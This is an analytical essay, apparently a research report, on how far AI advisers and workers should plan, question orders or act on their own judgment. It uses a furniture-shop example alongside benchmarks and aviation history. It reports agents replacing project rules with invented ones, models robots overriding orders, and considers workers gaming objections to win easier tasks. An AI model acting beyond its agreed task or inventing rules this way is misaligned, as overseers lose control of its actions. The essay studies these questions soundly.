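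An organisation could instead repeat the trial on itself, with its staff's general consent. Now and then, the adviser would argue for one of two acceptable options chosen by coin flip, and someone would record how often the planners went along. If planners follow the adviser on a share d of decisions and make up their own minds on the rest, they will match the coin on a share f of them, where

f = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 2f − 1

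The trial's 86% corresponds to d = 72%. A result near zero would suggest that the planners are deciding for themselves.

Planners could also write down their own choice before they see any advice. The organisation could then measure how often the advice changes their minds, and whether good advice does so more often than bad. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, people who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The 14-point difference is a rough measure of how well they could tell good advice from bad. For choices that take years to prove right or wrong, the organisation would have to plant some recommendations that it knows to be bad.

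If planners' reasons include something the adviser didn't supply, that is a useful sign that they thought about the advice. The more successful Kenyan entrepreneurs described their changes in terms specific to their own businesses. A shop manager who repeats the AI's three arguments in order may not have thought about the advice. A manager probably has if they say that correcting the dates will work, but only after the March sale, because the sales staff earn most of their commission then.

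The time planners spend on each recommendation is also worth watching. According to Wharton Human AI Research, the economist Gérard Cachon argues that careful review is useful less often as AI improves, so it costs a firm more to motivate its staff to do it. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a model to show that people who overrate an AI can cut their effort so much that a better AI produces worse results. For example, if an AI adviser is wrong 20% of the time and a manager catches half of its mistakes, 10% of its recommendations are uncaught mistakes. If a better adviser is wrong 12% of the time but the manager stops reading closely and catches none of its mistakes, that share rises to 12%.

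Finally, the organisation could occasionally take the adviser away for a week, which also helps people keep their skills. The shop's manager is probably still planning if they can say what to order next month and why, but if they can only wait until the AI is available again, it has been doing the planning for some time.

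## Should AI workers be able to question the subgoals they are given?

Advice reaches the manager before they choose a subgoal. A worker can also raise doubts afterwards, when it may have seen things the manager hasn't. If the shop gives the route worker its stock list, for example, the worker may notice that some sofas won't reach the warehouse in time for any van to deliver them as promised.

The table lists what a worker could do about a doubtful order, starting with the response that changes least about who decides.

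| What the worker does | At the shop | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks a question | Asks whether short routes or punctual ones matter more | The manager |
| Reports a problem | Notes that six of tomorrow's sofas aren't in stock | The manager, who now knows more |
| Proposes another subgoal | Suggests correcting the promised dates | The manager, from options the worker helped to frame |
| Refuses | Won't plan routes that need the vans to speed | The manager, but the worker has a veto |
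| Acts on a revised subgoal | Changes the promised dates itself | The worker |

### A robot that guesses what its owner wants

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out what a machine could gain by acting on its own reading of an order. In their model, a person and a robot want the same result, but only the person knows exactly what it is. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then does whatever it chooses. The value of action a in situation s is

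R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Here φ lists the action's features, such as the fuel it uses and the number of sofas that arrive on time, and θ lists the weight the person gives to each. The robot can see the features but not the weights.

The person sometimes gives the wrong order, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The chance that they order action a is proportional to exp(R(s, a)/β), where β measures how noisy their orders are. If β is close to zero, they nearly always order the best action, and if β is very large, their orders are almost random.

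An obedient robot carries out every order. The alternative is a robot that treats orders as evidence. It estimates the weights from everything the person has ordered so far and takes the action that is best under that estimate. The autonomy advantage is the average extra value it gets compared with obeying:

Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, person's order)]

Whenever the robot obeys, the difference between the two terms is zero, so the advantage can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys.

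At the shop, the manager might choose every evening between a plan that keeps the most promised times and one that uses the least fuel. The manager wants punctuality but orders the wrong plan one evening in five, and each wrong plan costs $100, so an obedient worker loses $20 an evening on average. A worker that treats orders as evidence starts with even odds on what the manager wants. Each order is four times as likely if the manager wants the plan it names, so after four orders for punctuality and one for fuel, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of punctuality. If the fuel order came last, the worker should ignore it, and it will be right about 98% of the time.

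Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot uses the average of the weights that are still plausible, and that it never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. In that case, each order rules out all the weights under which another action would be better, leaving only weights that favour the order, so the best robot obeys. If the person makes mistakes, the robot gradually learns to spot them, until it obeys only the orders that are right.

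When people make more mistakes, a robot has more to gain from questioning their orders, but the gain takes longer to achieve. If the manager is wrong two evenings in five, an obedient worker loses $40 an evening instead of $20. But each order now shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5 instead of 4, so a worker needs about 55 evenings on average to reach odds of at least 64 to 1, up from about 5. Simulations by Milli and colleagues, with ten possible actions and ten features, show the same pattern.

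### When the robot misunderstands the person

The proofs assume that the robot knows which features the person might care about and what kind of mistakes the person makes. But Milli and colleagues think a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

A wrong guess about how often people err does not always do much harm. Some robots pick the weights that make the person's past orders most likely, and these robots act the same whatever error rate they assume. At the shop, such a worker goes with whichever plan the manager has ordered more often. The theoretically best robot is more sensitive to the guess because it also uses its prior beliefs. If it starts out believing that the manager is ten times as likely to want fuel savings as punctuality, and then gets two orders for punctuality, it will follow them if it assumes that one order in five is a mistake and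 override them if it assumes two in five.

Missing features are much more dangerous than irrelevant extra ones. Suppose the manager orders a slower route that uses more fuel so that the drivers can have lunch, but the worker's model contains only time and fuel. The route is worse on both counts, so the worker treats the order as a mistake and cuts the lunch break every time. In the simulations, robots that were missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still ended up with the full advantage.

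Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience, for example by giving them too many features instead of too few. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often it would have followed each one if it had been the first it received. If it wouldn't have done so nearly always, it is probably missing something the person cares about and should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this check improved the results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when none were.

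Another limitation of the model matters more for planning. The person in the model knows the goal and gives wrong orders at random, whereas the shop's manager is wrong about why deliveries are late and orders better routes every time. If a worker in the model knew that correcting the dates would prevent more late deliveries, it would look for a reason why the manager kept ordering better routes. It might conclude that the manager wants to keep peace with the sales staff, and continue to obey. So the theorems are a good argument for correcting careless orders, but they don't show that a worker could correct a mistaken belief.

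In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI should protect people's ability to reach many different goals, without guessing which one they have. They argue that this would favour following orders and accepting correction, but their evidence for how such a system would behave comes from simplified examples.

### What an objection adds

A worker that objects tells the manager what it has noticed and then does what the manager decides. The manager may change the order, so the result can be better than the original order would have produced, even though the worker never disobeys. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes each order is fixed.

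The gain then depends on whether the manager recognises a good objection. Suppose the manager accepts 34% of right objections and 20% of wrong ones. People in Berger and colleagues' data switched to an AI's answer at these rates when it was right and wrong, respectively. Suppose also that a right change prevents 30 late deliveries a week and a wrong one causes 30. If a share q of the objections are right, the average gain per objection is 30 × (0.34q − 0.20(1 − q)). If the worker acts on its own view instead, the average gain is 30 × (q − (1 − q)).

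| Share of objections that are right | Gain if the manager decides | Gain if the worker acts on its own view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.5 | −6 |
| 60% | 3.7 | 6 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 18 |
| 95% | 9.4 | 27 |

In this example, leaving the decision with the manager is better than letting the worker act on its objections if fewer than about 55% of them are right. If a wrong change does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, that threshold rises to about 92%. As with advice, the shop loses more by keeping the manager in charge as the worker improves.

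### Do AI workers notice that something is wrong?

Asking is the mildest response, and there is good evidence that it helps. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software problems and used an AI model to remove much of the detail from each description. Coding agents then worked either with no way to ask for more or with a simulated user who had the full description. Requiring the agents to ask raised performance by up to 74%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89% of what it achieved with the full description.

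The agents were much worse at realising that they needed to ask. In another test, each agent received either a full or a shortened description and was allowed to ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened descriptions. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of them and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. All of these models are now old.

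Newer models also gain a lot from asking questions. *SWE-Clar* instructed agents to clarify important details before building anything. Asking a simulated client questions raised the share of freelance jobs that GPT-5.6 Luna completed from 6% to 49%, and having the full requirements raised it to 75%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

Whether a model asks also seems to depend on how people set it up. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while one that looks for disagreements between several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studied vague instructions for running and maintaining software. Agents that stopped either asked a question or quietly left the job undone, and they hardly ever refused. One model asked three times as often in software made by its own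 developer, perhaps because that software gave it a dedicated tool for asking. Training can help too. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer did as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

In most of these tests, the user already knew the answer. But the shop's manager doesn't know why the deliveries are late, so asking wouldn't uncover the reason. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested something closer to the manager's situation. In one of its examples, an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks for a program that retries them. The shop's records show that customers whose payments timed out have usually paid already, so a simple retry would charge them twice.

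Their benchmark has 64 such tasks, in software and research. The owner of each task doesn't know some of its requirements or is wrong about them, but an agent can work them out from the project's records or by running tests. Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks when the instructions listed every requirement. With the owner's partial instructions, success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, even though the researchers had told the models to treat the instructions as evidence. Models told to follow the instructions literally did even worse. Having the agents write a plan first didn't help, because they often stopped investigating too early.

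The researchers also examined 100 failures, including some by much weaker models. In 10, the agent built what the owner wrongly believed was needed, although the records contradicted it. In 21, a test the agent had run showed the problem, and the agent changed nothing. But in 25, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one it had made up, and then stuck to it. Those 25 cases are a reason to be careful about letting workers act on their own judgment of an order. The benchmark scores only the finished work, so it doesn't show how often an agent would have warned the owner and left the decision to them.

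### First officers and captains

People also find it hard to question orders, and airlines have tried to train them to do it. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a fault in the landing gear. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not responding to what the crew told him about the fuel. It also found that the other two people in the cockpit had either not understood how urgent the situation was or not made that clear to him.

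Airlines went on to develop crew resource management, which trains junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. The need for it went beyond one crash. In 1994 the Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part, and found that in 31 of them crew members had not properly monitored or challenged someone's mistakes. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. This suggests first officers find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse, though captains may also take the controls more often when a flight is difficult.

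*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations of the training and found large effects on crews' attitudes and behaviour and a smaller one on their knowledge. Airline accidents are so rare that it is much harder to show whether the training prevents them. The study is fairly good evidence that people can learn to raise and accept objections, but weaker evidence of how useful those objections are.

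The comparison with AI workers is imperfect. A first officer sees the same instruments as the captain, has trained for much the same job, and shares the risk of a crash. The route worker may see only tomorrow's addresses, and nothing happens to it if the shop fails. But captains had to learn to listen, and the shop's manager would have to as well. A manager who turns down two thirds of good objections loses most of what even an excellent worker could contribute by objecting.

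### What the rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, compares a model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request goes against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. If the user seems to have made a mistake, the model should ask before doing anything costly. If a broader task would give much better results, the model should propose it to the user. It must not go beyond the agreed task without approval, even when that seems best for the user.

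Under these rules, the route worker may suggest correcting the promised dates but may not correct them itself. OpenAI also warns against asking for too many confirmations, because users may start approving everything out of habit. It acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the rules in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, the kind of problem behind the manager's order.

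Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, generally favours good judgment over strict rules, but it asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. The section *Being Broadly Safe* says this "does not mean blind obedience", but Claude should not actively resist authorised people who, for example, tell it to stop. Anthropic's reason is that current models can make mistakes or do harm because of mistaken beliefs. Milli and colleagues similarly favour obedience because a robot can be confidently wrong about what people want.

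Companies also have to decide which refusals a user can overrule. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should be able to refuse orders but must always give its reasons. Their examples include a robot guide dog that won't cross on a green light because a driver is running the red. They sort refusals by whether the user may override them.

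| Why the machine refuses | Can the user override it? |
| --- | --- |
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The machine has something more important to do, or another machine is responsible for the job | In an emergency |

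Under one untested proposal, a user who overrides a refusal has to accept liability for what follows. Some of it is contentious. Many people would not want a machine to break the law just because its owner had agreed to take the blame. OpenAI's highest-ranking rules, which users can't override, prohibit some illegal acts.

The table doesn't list failure to achieve what the user wants as a reason to refuse an order. An order for better routes is safe, legal and possible, so a worker under this scheme would have no grounds to refuse it. This seems right, because refusing would stop the routing without correcting the dates, and the manager might have good reasons the worker doesn't know about. The worker can still report the problem or propose something else.

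### Can a worker with a short horizon judge a subgoal?

Developers give workers short horizons so that they won't care about later consequences, but a subgoal is usually good or bad because of its later consequences. The proofs by Milli and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they mostly assume that each round is independent of the next, so their robot can judge an order by looking only at the current round. In Dietterich's terms, a worker that judges subgoals also has to know C, the value of everything that happens after the step is finished.

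Ngo argued that a worker with short-term goals may still have to think far ahead. A manager could give the worker a separate task of explaining what might go wrong with an order, then approve or reject the explanation that evening. The worker would have to consider the order's long-term effects, but its goal would only be to get the explanation approved.

It is harder to give the worker a reason to object honestly. If the shop scores only the route sheet, the worker gains nothing by mentioning the promised dates. It might even learn to object to difficult orders so that the manager replaces them with easier ones. If the shop scores objections by how much the manager likes them, the worker may learn to raise doubts the manager already has. If the shop waits a year to see which objections were right, it is relying on the long-term outcome feedback it wanted to avoid. Using one AI to question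 orders and another to carry them out would at least remove the incentive to ask for easier work.

But some useful objections need no foresight. For example, the worker could note on tonight's route sheet that six of tomorrow's sofas will be late on any route because they don't reach the warehouse until Thursday. The manager can check this against the stock list in a few minutes. If the worker writes the same note every evening for a month, the manager may well work out that the dates are the problem, although the worker has never looked beyond the next day's deliveries.

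## In which fields does planning, and not execution, set the limit?

People who do all the planning themselves lose something only if a better plan would have changed the result. In some fields the workers couldn't carry out a better plan, and in others no planner, human or AI, can see far enough ahead to find one.

### Better plan or better worker?

A rough test is whether a better plan or a better worker would improve the result more. At the shop, making the half-effective route worker perfect would prevent another 30 late deliveries a week. Telling it to correct the promised dates would prevent only another 15, so the shop should start by improving the worker.

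Now suppose the worker achieves a share e of what a perfect worker would on any project. Switching projects prevents another 30e late deliveries, and perfecting the worker prevents another 60(1 − e), so the shop gains more from switching when e is above 2/3. The definition of planning-bound sets a lower threshold, e = 1/2, because planning loss assumes a perfect worker and is therefore 30 rather than 30e. When e is between 1/2 and 2/3, the task is already planning-bound, but the shop still gains more from perfecting the worker than from switching projects.

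The test changes either the plan or the worker and keeps the other the same. For example, when agents took over existing software projects, correct requirements raised their success rate only from about 5% to 8%, so a better worker would have helped far more than a better plan on those tasks. But if nobody can think of a better plan, it is only possible to test a better worker.

### Ten times faster at most

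The test concerns quality. Planning can also limit speed, which is a separate matter. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of that limit. If a share p of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Suppose a project at the shop takes 100 hours, of which the manager spends 10 planning and the worker 90 carrying out the plan.

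| Worker's speed | Total hours | Speed-up | Planning's share of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As before | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Infinitely fast | 10 | 10 | 100% |

If people do 10 hours of the work in a 100-hour project, the project can go at most ten times faster, however fast the worker gets. If the manager also has to read and approve 50 of the worker's steps, at six minutes each, people's share rises to 15 hours and the limit falls to about 6.7 times. Waiting for results also sets a limit. A six-week project that includes a four-week trial with real customers can go at most 1.5 times faster, because a faster worker doesn't shorten the trial.

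A limit on speed doesn't make the plan worse. The shop still prevents the same 60 late deliveries, and does so sooner. But the two limits can affect each other, because the manager has more reason to hurry when the worker is fast. Cutting the planning from 10 hours to 5 saves 5% of the total time with the original worker and 50% with an infinitely fast one. A company that competes on speed may therefore end up with worse plans, even though its people are as able as before.

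### The argument that little is lost

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that keeping people in charge of long-term plans has little downside. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive who uses AI engineers and advisers.

Barak and Edelman distinguish two kinds of job. Engineers and programmers make things, such as bridge designs, that other people can judge on their merits when they are finished. The leaders of companies and countries choose strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until long afterwards. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may become far better than people at processing information, but they think this skill helps less the longer the planning horizon. The affairs of large numbers of people are chaotic, so small differences early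 on lead to large and unpredictable ones later. A sophisticated forecast beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin at first, but its errors grow until it does no better than the rule.

A chess program can justify giving up its queen by working through every reply and every answer to that reply. A company's rivals and customers don't keep to a list of legal moves, so a long chain of predictions about them soon goes wrong. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. If they are right, people can keep doing the long-term planning and lose very little by it.

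Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 above. The company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

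### What the critics replied

One commenter on the essay accepted that extra skill stops helping at very long horizons, but pointed out that it also makes little difference at very short ones, where everyone predicts well. The advantage would then be largest somewhere in the middle. As a toy example, suppose a plan works only if every prediction in a series is right, the predictions are independent, and one planner gets each right 80% of the time and another 90%. The gap between their chances of success is 10 percentage points with one prediction, about 27 with six, and about 11 with twenty.

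| Predictions in a row | Planner who is right 80% of the time | Planner who is right 90% of the time | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 22 |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 27 |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 24 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% | 4 |

The better planner's advantage peaks at six predictions and is nearly gone by thirty. The calculation does not account for real planners' ability to revise a plan when a prediction fails. Still, Barak and Edelman could be wrong about next year even if they are right about the next thirty years, and most of what companies plan is closer to next year.

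Another critic thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. In a chaotic system that stays within a fixed range, as the weather does, knowing the starting point eventually stops helping a forecaster. But economic output and technology have long kept growing without settling into such a range. One answer was that the growth follows a simple trend, which a simple rule can capture, and that everything else is noise. The critic replied that fast and slow processes run side by side, and that the state the fast ones settle into steers the slow ones, so a planner can start from the slow processes and work back to the fast ones. For example, nobody at the shop can predict how deliveries will go on a given Tuesday in two years, but its usual punctuality shapes its reputation over that time. A manager who wants a good reputation by then can work out how many sofas have to arrive on time each week. That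 seems right, though a human planner could see it too.

The Swedish scores are the weakest part of the case. In the essay's own table, company heads score higher at larger companies, from 5.8 at those with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 at the largest. A commenter mentioned a study of the same Swedish records in which ability also rose with a company's assets and its chief's pay, although not steeply. Boards may also choose people for their contacts or confidence, in which case the scores reflect what gets someone the job rather than what would help them do it. And all the scores come from people, so they are weak evidence about a planner far outside the human range.

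Barak and Edelman answer the point about boards by arguing that large companies pay their chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if that raised profits. This argument has some force, but it depends on boards being able to tell who would do better, which is hard for the reason the essay gives.

Even if AI planning made a company only slightly more profitable, most companies might adopt it once their rivals had, unless a rule or an agreement stopped them all.

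### Picking winners

The essay dates from the time of GPT-3, and there is now some direct evidence. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and AI models to predict which projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products, would raise the most money. They used 30 technology projects that were still collecting funds, so nobody could look up the answer. The people and the models read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The models compared every possible pair of projects, and 346 people with management experience collectively did the same. Three investors with business school training each ranked all 30.

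| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by their top five, as a share of the true top five's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Strongest investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| The managers together | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best model was right about four times in five. The strongest human was right 67% of the time in the paper's detailed results, though its introduction gives roughly three in five. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than the model alone. If the shop's manager in the earlier example judged plans as well as that investor, choosing the best of ten plans would prevent about 54 late deliveries a week, compared with about 63 if the manager judged as well as the model.

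The managers ordered most pairs little better than chance, but the last column shows that they spotted the few projects that raised nearly all the money about as well as the best models did. An investor who funds only five projects would have done fine with their rankings. With 30 projects, the difference in correlation between the best model and the best investor is also just small enough that it could be luck.

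Choosing which venture to fund is almost pure planning, because the investor's result depends on the choice and not on skill in transferring the money. Planning therefore sets the limit in this field, and AI seems to judge ventures better than most people do. But the projects in the tournament closed within weeks. Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well over periods that short, and the tournament can't show whether the advantage holds over ten years.

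### Running a company that doesn't exist

Simulations can cover longer periods. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put AI models in charge of an imaginary software company for 500 days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and set prices, advertising, research spending and much else. It had to infer how satisfied its customers were from cancellations and complaints. The researchers ran each of 16 models three times.

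Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million in its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs. A short program without AI, which kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers, made $15.8 million.

This supports Barak and Edelman less than it first appears to. A simple rule did beat every sophisticated planner, but the researchers found that rule by trying many versions in the simulation, which no real chief executive can do. The models also lost money when the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, so a distant horizon can't be the whole problem. The researchers loosely estimated the best possible result at $2.2 billion, more than a hundred times what the rule made. If that is anywhere near right, a better planner could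 have made far more.

The newer models do better against simple rules, at least in a different simulation. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight AI-run companies competed in one market for 500 days. GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average and GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000, while a company that followed a fixed rule lost $47,000. Qwen 3.8 Max came out slightly ahead, and the other five models did worse than the rule. In *FM-Bench* (2026), models ran a football club for twenty simulated years, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 95% as high as a player with privileged information.

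These simulations suggest that planning, rather than execution, limits how well AI can run a company. Most models in *CEO-Bench* could query the databases and issue valid orders but failed to keep to a sensible strategy. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with five small or older models that had to move money between a company's divisions. The models' plans obeyed the rules in 60 of 65 cases, and their most common fault was moving too little money.

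These results don't show how much a company loses by keeping a human chief, because no people played the same simulations. The simulated companies also operate under fixed rules, so planning twenty years ahead for them may be easier than planning five years ahead for a real company.

### A day's more warning

Weather is Barak and Edelman's example of a chaotic system in which extra skill soon stops helping. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Yet AI has recently delayed that point for hurricanes. A Google DeepMind model now forecasts them three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report.

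When Hurricane Isaias formed in autumn 2026, conventional models at first predicted it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western end of Florida from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The same model had forecast a week before the storm formed that a tropical cyclone might develop.

This shows that forecasters can mistake the limit of their methods for the limit of what anyone could predict. It doesn't refute the argument about chaos, since even the new model will be useless far enough ahead. But before AI, a plot of forecast errors would have looked much like the curve in Barak and Edelman's essay, and its plateau didn't mark the true limit. The same could be true of companies, where hardly anyone has plotted the errors. Companies differ from storms, though, in that a rival may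 change course after learning of a company's plan.

Specialists still decide which models to trust and how to blend them, because individual models can "wildly flip" between one run and the next, Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center told AFP. They also look at live data from aircraft and satellites. This takes skilled judgment, but most of it goes into carrying out a fixed task, predicting where the storm will go, and a better worker improves that prediction directly. Deciding when to evacuate a town is a planning problem, and the extra day gives the people deciding more time and more choices.

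### Where a computer can check

Planning limits the result least where people can state the goal exactly and a computer can check whether the work has reached it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example so far, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the classification lists the basic pieces from which mathematicians can build every finite group. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and fills roughly 15,000 pages. In 2026, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, in 24 days.

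Most of the planning was decades old, since the agents followed the published proof and started from a blueprint of milestones that the staff gave them. But part of that plan was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, had a problem, and the project reached that step by another route. The mistake had been in the literature for years, but it couldn't have remained in the formal proof because Lean rejects proofs with gaps.

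Claude agents had much less of a plan from people when they proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. They produced tens of thousands of intermediate theorems, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026). Each theorem was in effect a subgoal, and no manager could have picked them all in eleven days. By Amdahl's law, if mathematicians had needed to approve each one, the team would have spent nearly all its time on approvals.

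Letting AI choose the subgoals is also fairly safe in such a project. A useless intermediate theorem wastes some computing time, and nobody can prove a false one. People mainly have to check that the final Lean statement, which is one line long for Fermat's Last Theorem, means what they think it means. At the shop, an AI that picks a bad subgoal may drive away the drivers, and no program will detect the mistake that evening.

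These differences give a rough answer for each field. The table describes AI workers as of late 2026, and more of its entries will change from execution to planning as workers improve.

| Field | What mostly limits the result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formalising a known proof | Execution, until recently | The goal is exact and a computer checks every step, so bad subgoals do little harm |
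| Forecasting a hurricane's path | Execution | The task is fixed, the answer arrives within days, and better models have added a day's warning |
| Changing existing software to a known specification | Execution | Agents mostly failed even with the correct requirements |
| Planning delivery routes | Execution with a weak worker, planning with a strong one | No route can keep a promise that the vans can't meet |
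| Deciding what software to build | Planning | People may notice a missing requirement only when they use the program |
| Choosing ventures to fund | Planning | The result depends almost entirely on the choice |
| Running a company for a year or more | Planning, probably | AI models gave valid orders but kept to poor strategies, and nobody has tested people in the same simulations |
| Governing a country for decades | Unknown | Results come late and depend heavily on luck, so a bad plan is hard to tell from a good one |

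## Do institutions plan better for AI workers than individuals do?

A group can do the planning instead of one person. Suppose a committee from the furniture shop's office, vans, warehouse and sales floor chooses the subgoals. The salesperson knows that the shop promises dates its vans can't meet. If that comes up at the first meeting, the planning ceiling rises from 60 late deliveries prevented a week to 90, although nobody has become a better judge of plans. This is a small example of Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge.

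A group can also average out its members' mistakes, find faults in their ideas, and remember what went wrong last time. Each of these benefits depends on conditions that the shop may not meet. For example, the salesperson knows the most about the problem but earns commission on those promises, and so has a reason to keep quiet.

### What a vote adds

Suppose the committee has to choose between two projects, one of which is better. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gets such a choice right. If n is odd and each of n members votes for the better project with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

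P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Each term is the chance that exactly k members are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick those k members.

| Members | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column could well describe the shop. If the staff blame traffic because that is what the drivers complain about, each may be right only 40% of the time, and the shop would do better to let one randomly chosen person decide than to let eleven vote. The shop can't learn from the theorem which column it is in. The theorem also requires independent votes, and people who have all heard the same complaints don't vote independently.

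### Errors that members share

The effect of shared errors is easiest to calculate when members estimate a number, such as how many late deliveries a plan would prevent. Suppose their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

σ²(n + n(n − 1)ρ)/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The first n in the brackets on the left comes from each member's own error, and n(n − 1)ρ comes from the overlap between every pair. As n grows, the unshared part of the error shrinks toward zero and the shared part remains. With ρ = 0.3, a committee of ten has 37% of one member's variance, and adding more members can't reduce it below 30%. Even an unlimited committee is then only about as good as three or four people whose errors are independent.

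This carries over to choosing among plans. A manager whose scores had a correlation of r = 0.3 with the plans' true quality could prevent 49 late deliveries a week by picking the best of ten. If each score is the true quality plus an error, a committee that averages its members' scores does better:

| Who scores the ten plans | Correlation with true quality | Late deliveries prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
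| One manager | 0.30 | 49 |
| Ten such people, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.46 | 54 |
| Any number of such people, errors correlated at 0.3 | at most 0.50 | at most 55 |
| Ten such people, independent errors | 0.71 | 62 |

The average estimate of ten independent judges can be more accurate than the average of any number of judges who share some of the same errors. If every member of a group misjudges a plan's effect on late deliveries by 20 in the same direction, the group's average is also off by 20.

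### Forecasting teams and markets

The best evidence on groups comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, ran tournaments in which it paid five university groups to predict events such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The tournaments scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probabilities and what happened, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which members of one group helped write.

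The winner, the Good Judgment Project, beat the simple average of its crowd's forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (*Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014) credit teams and prediction markets, training against common biases, elite teams for the best forecasters, and better ways of combining forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests that traders think it about 70% likely. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading, which draws in knowledge from people who would not sit on a committee.

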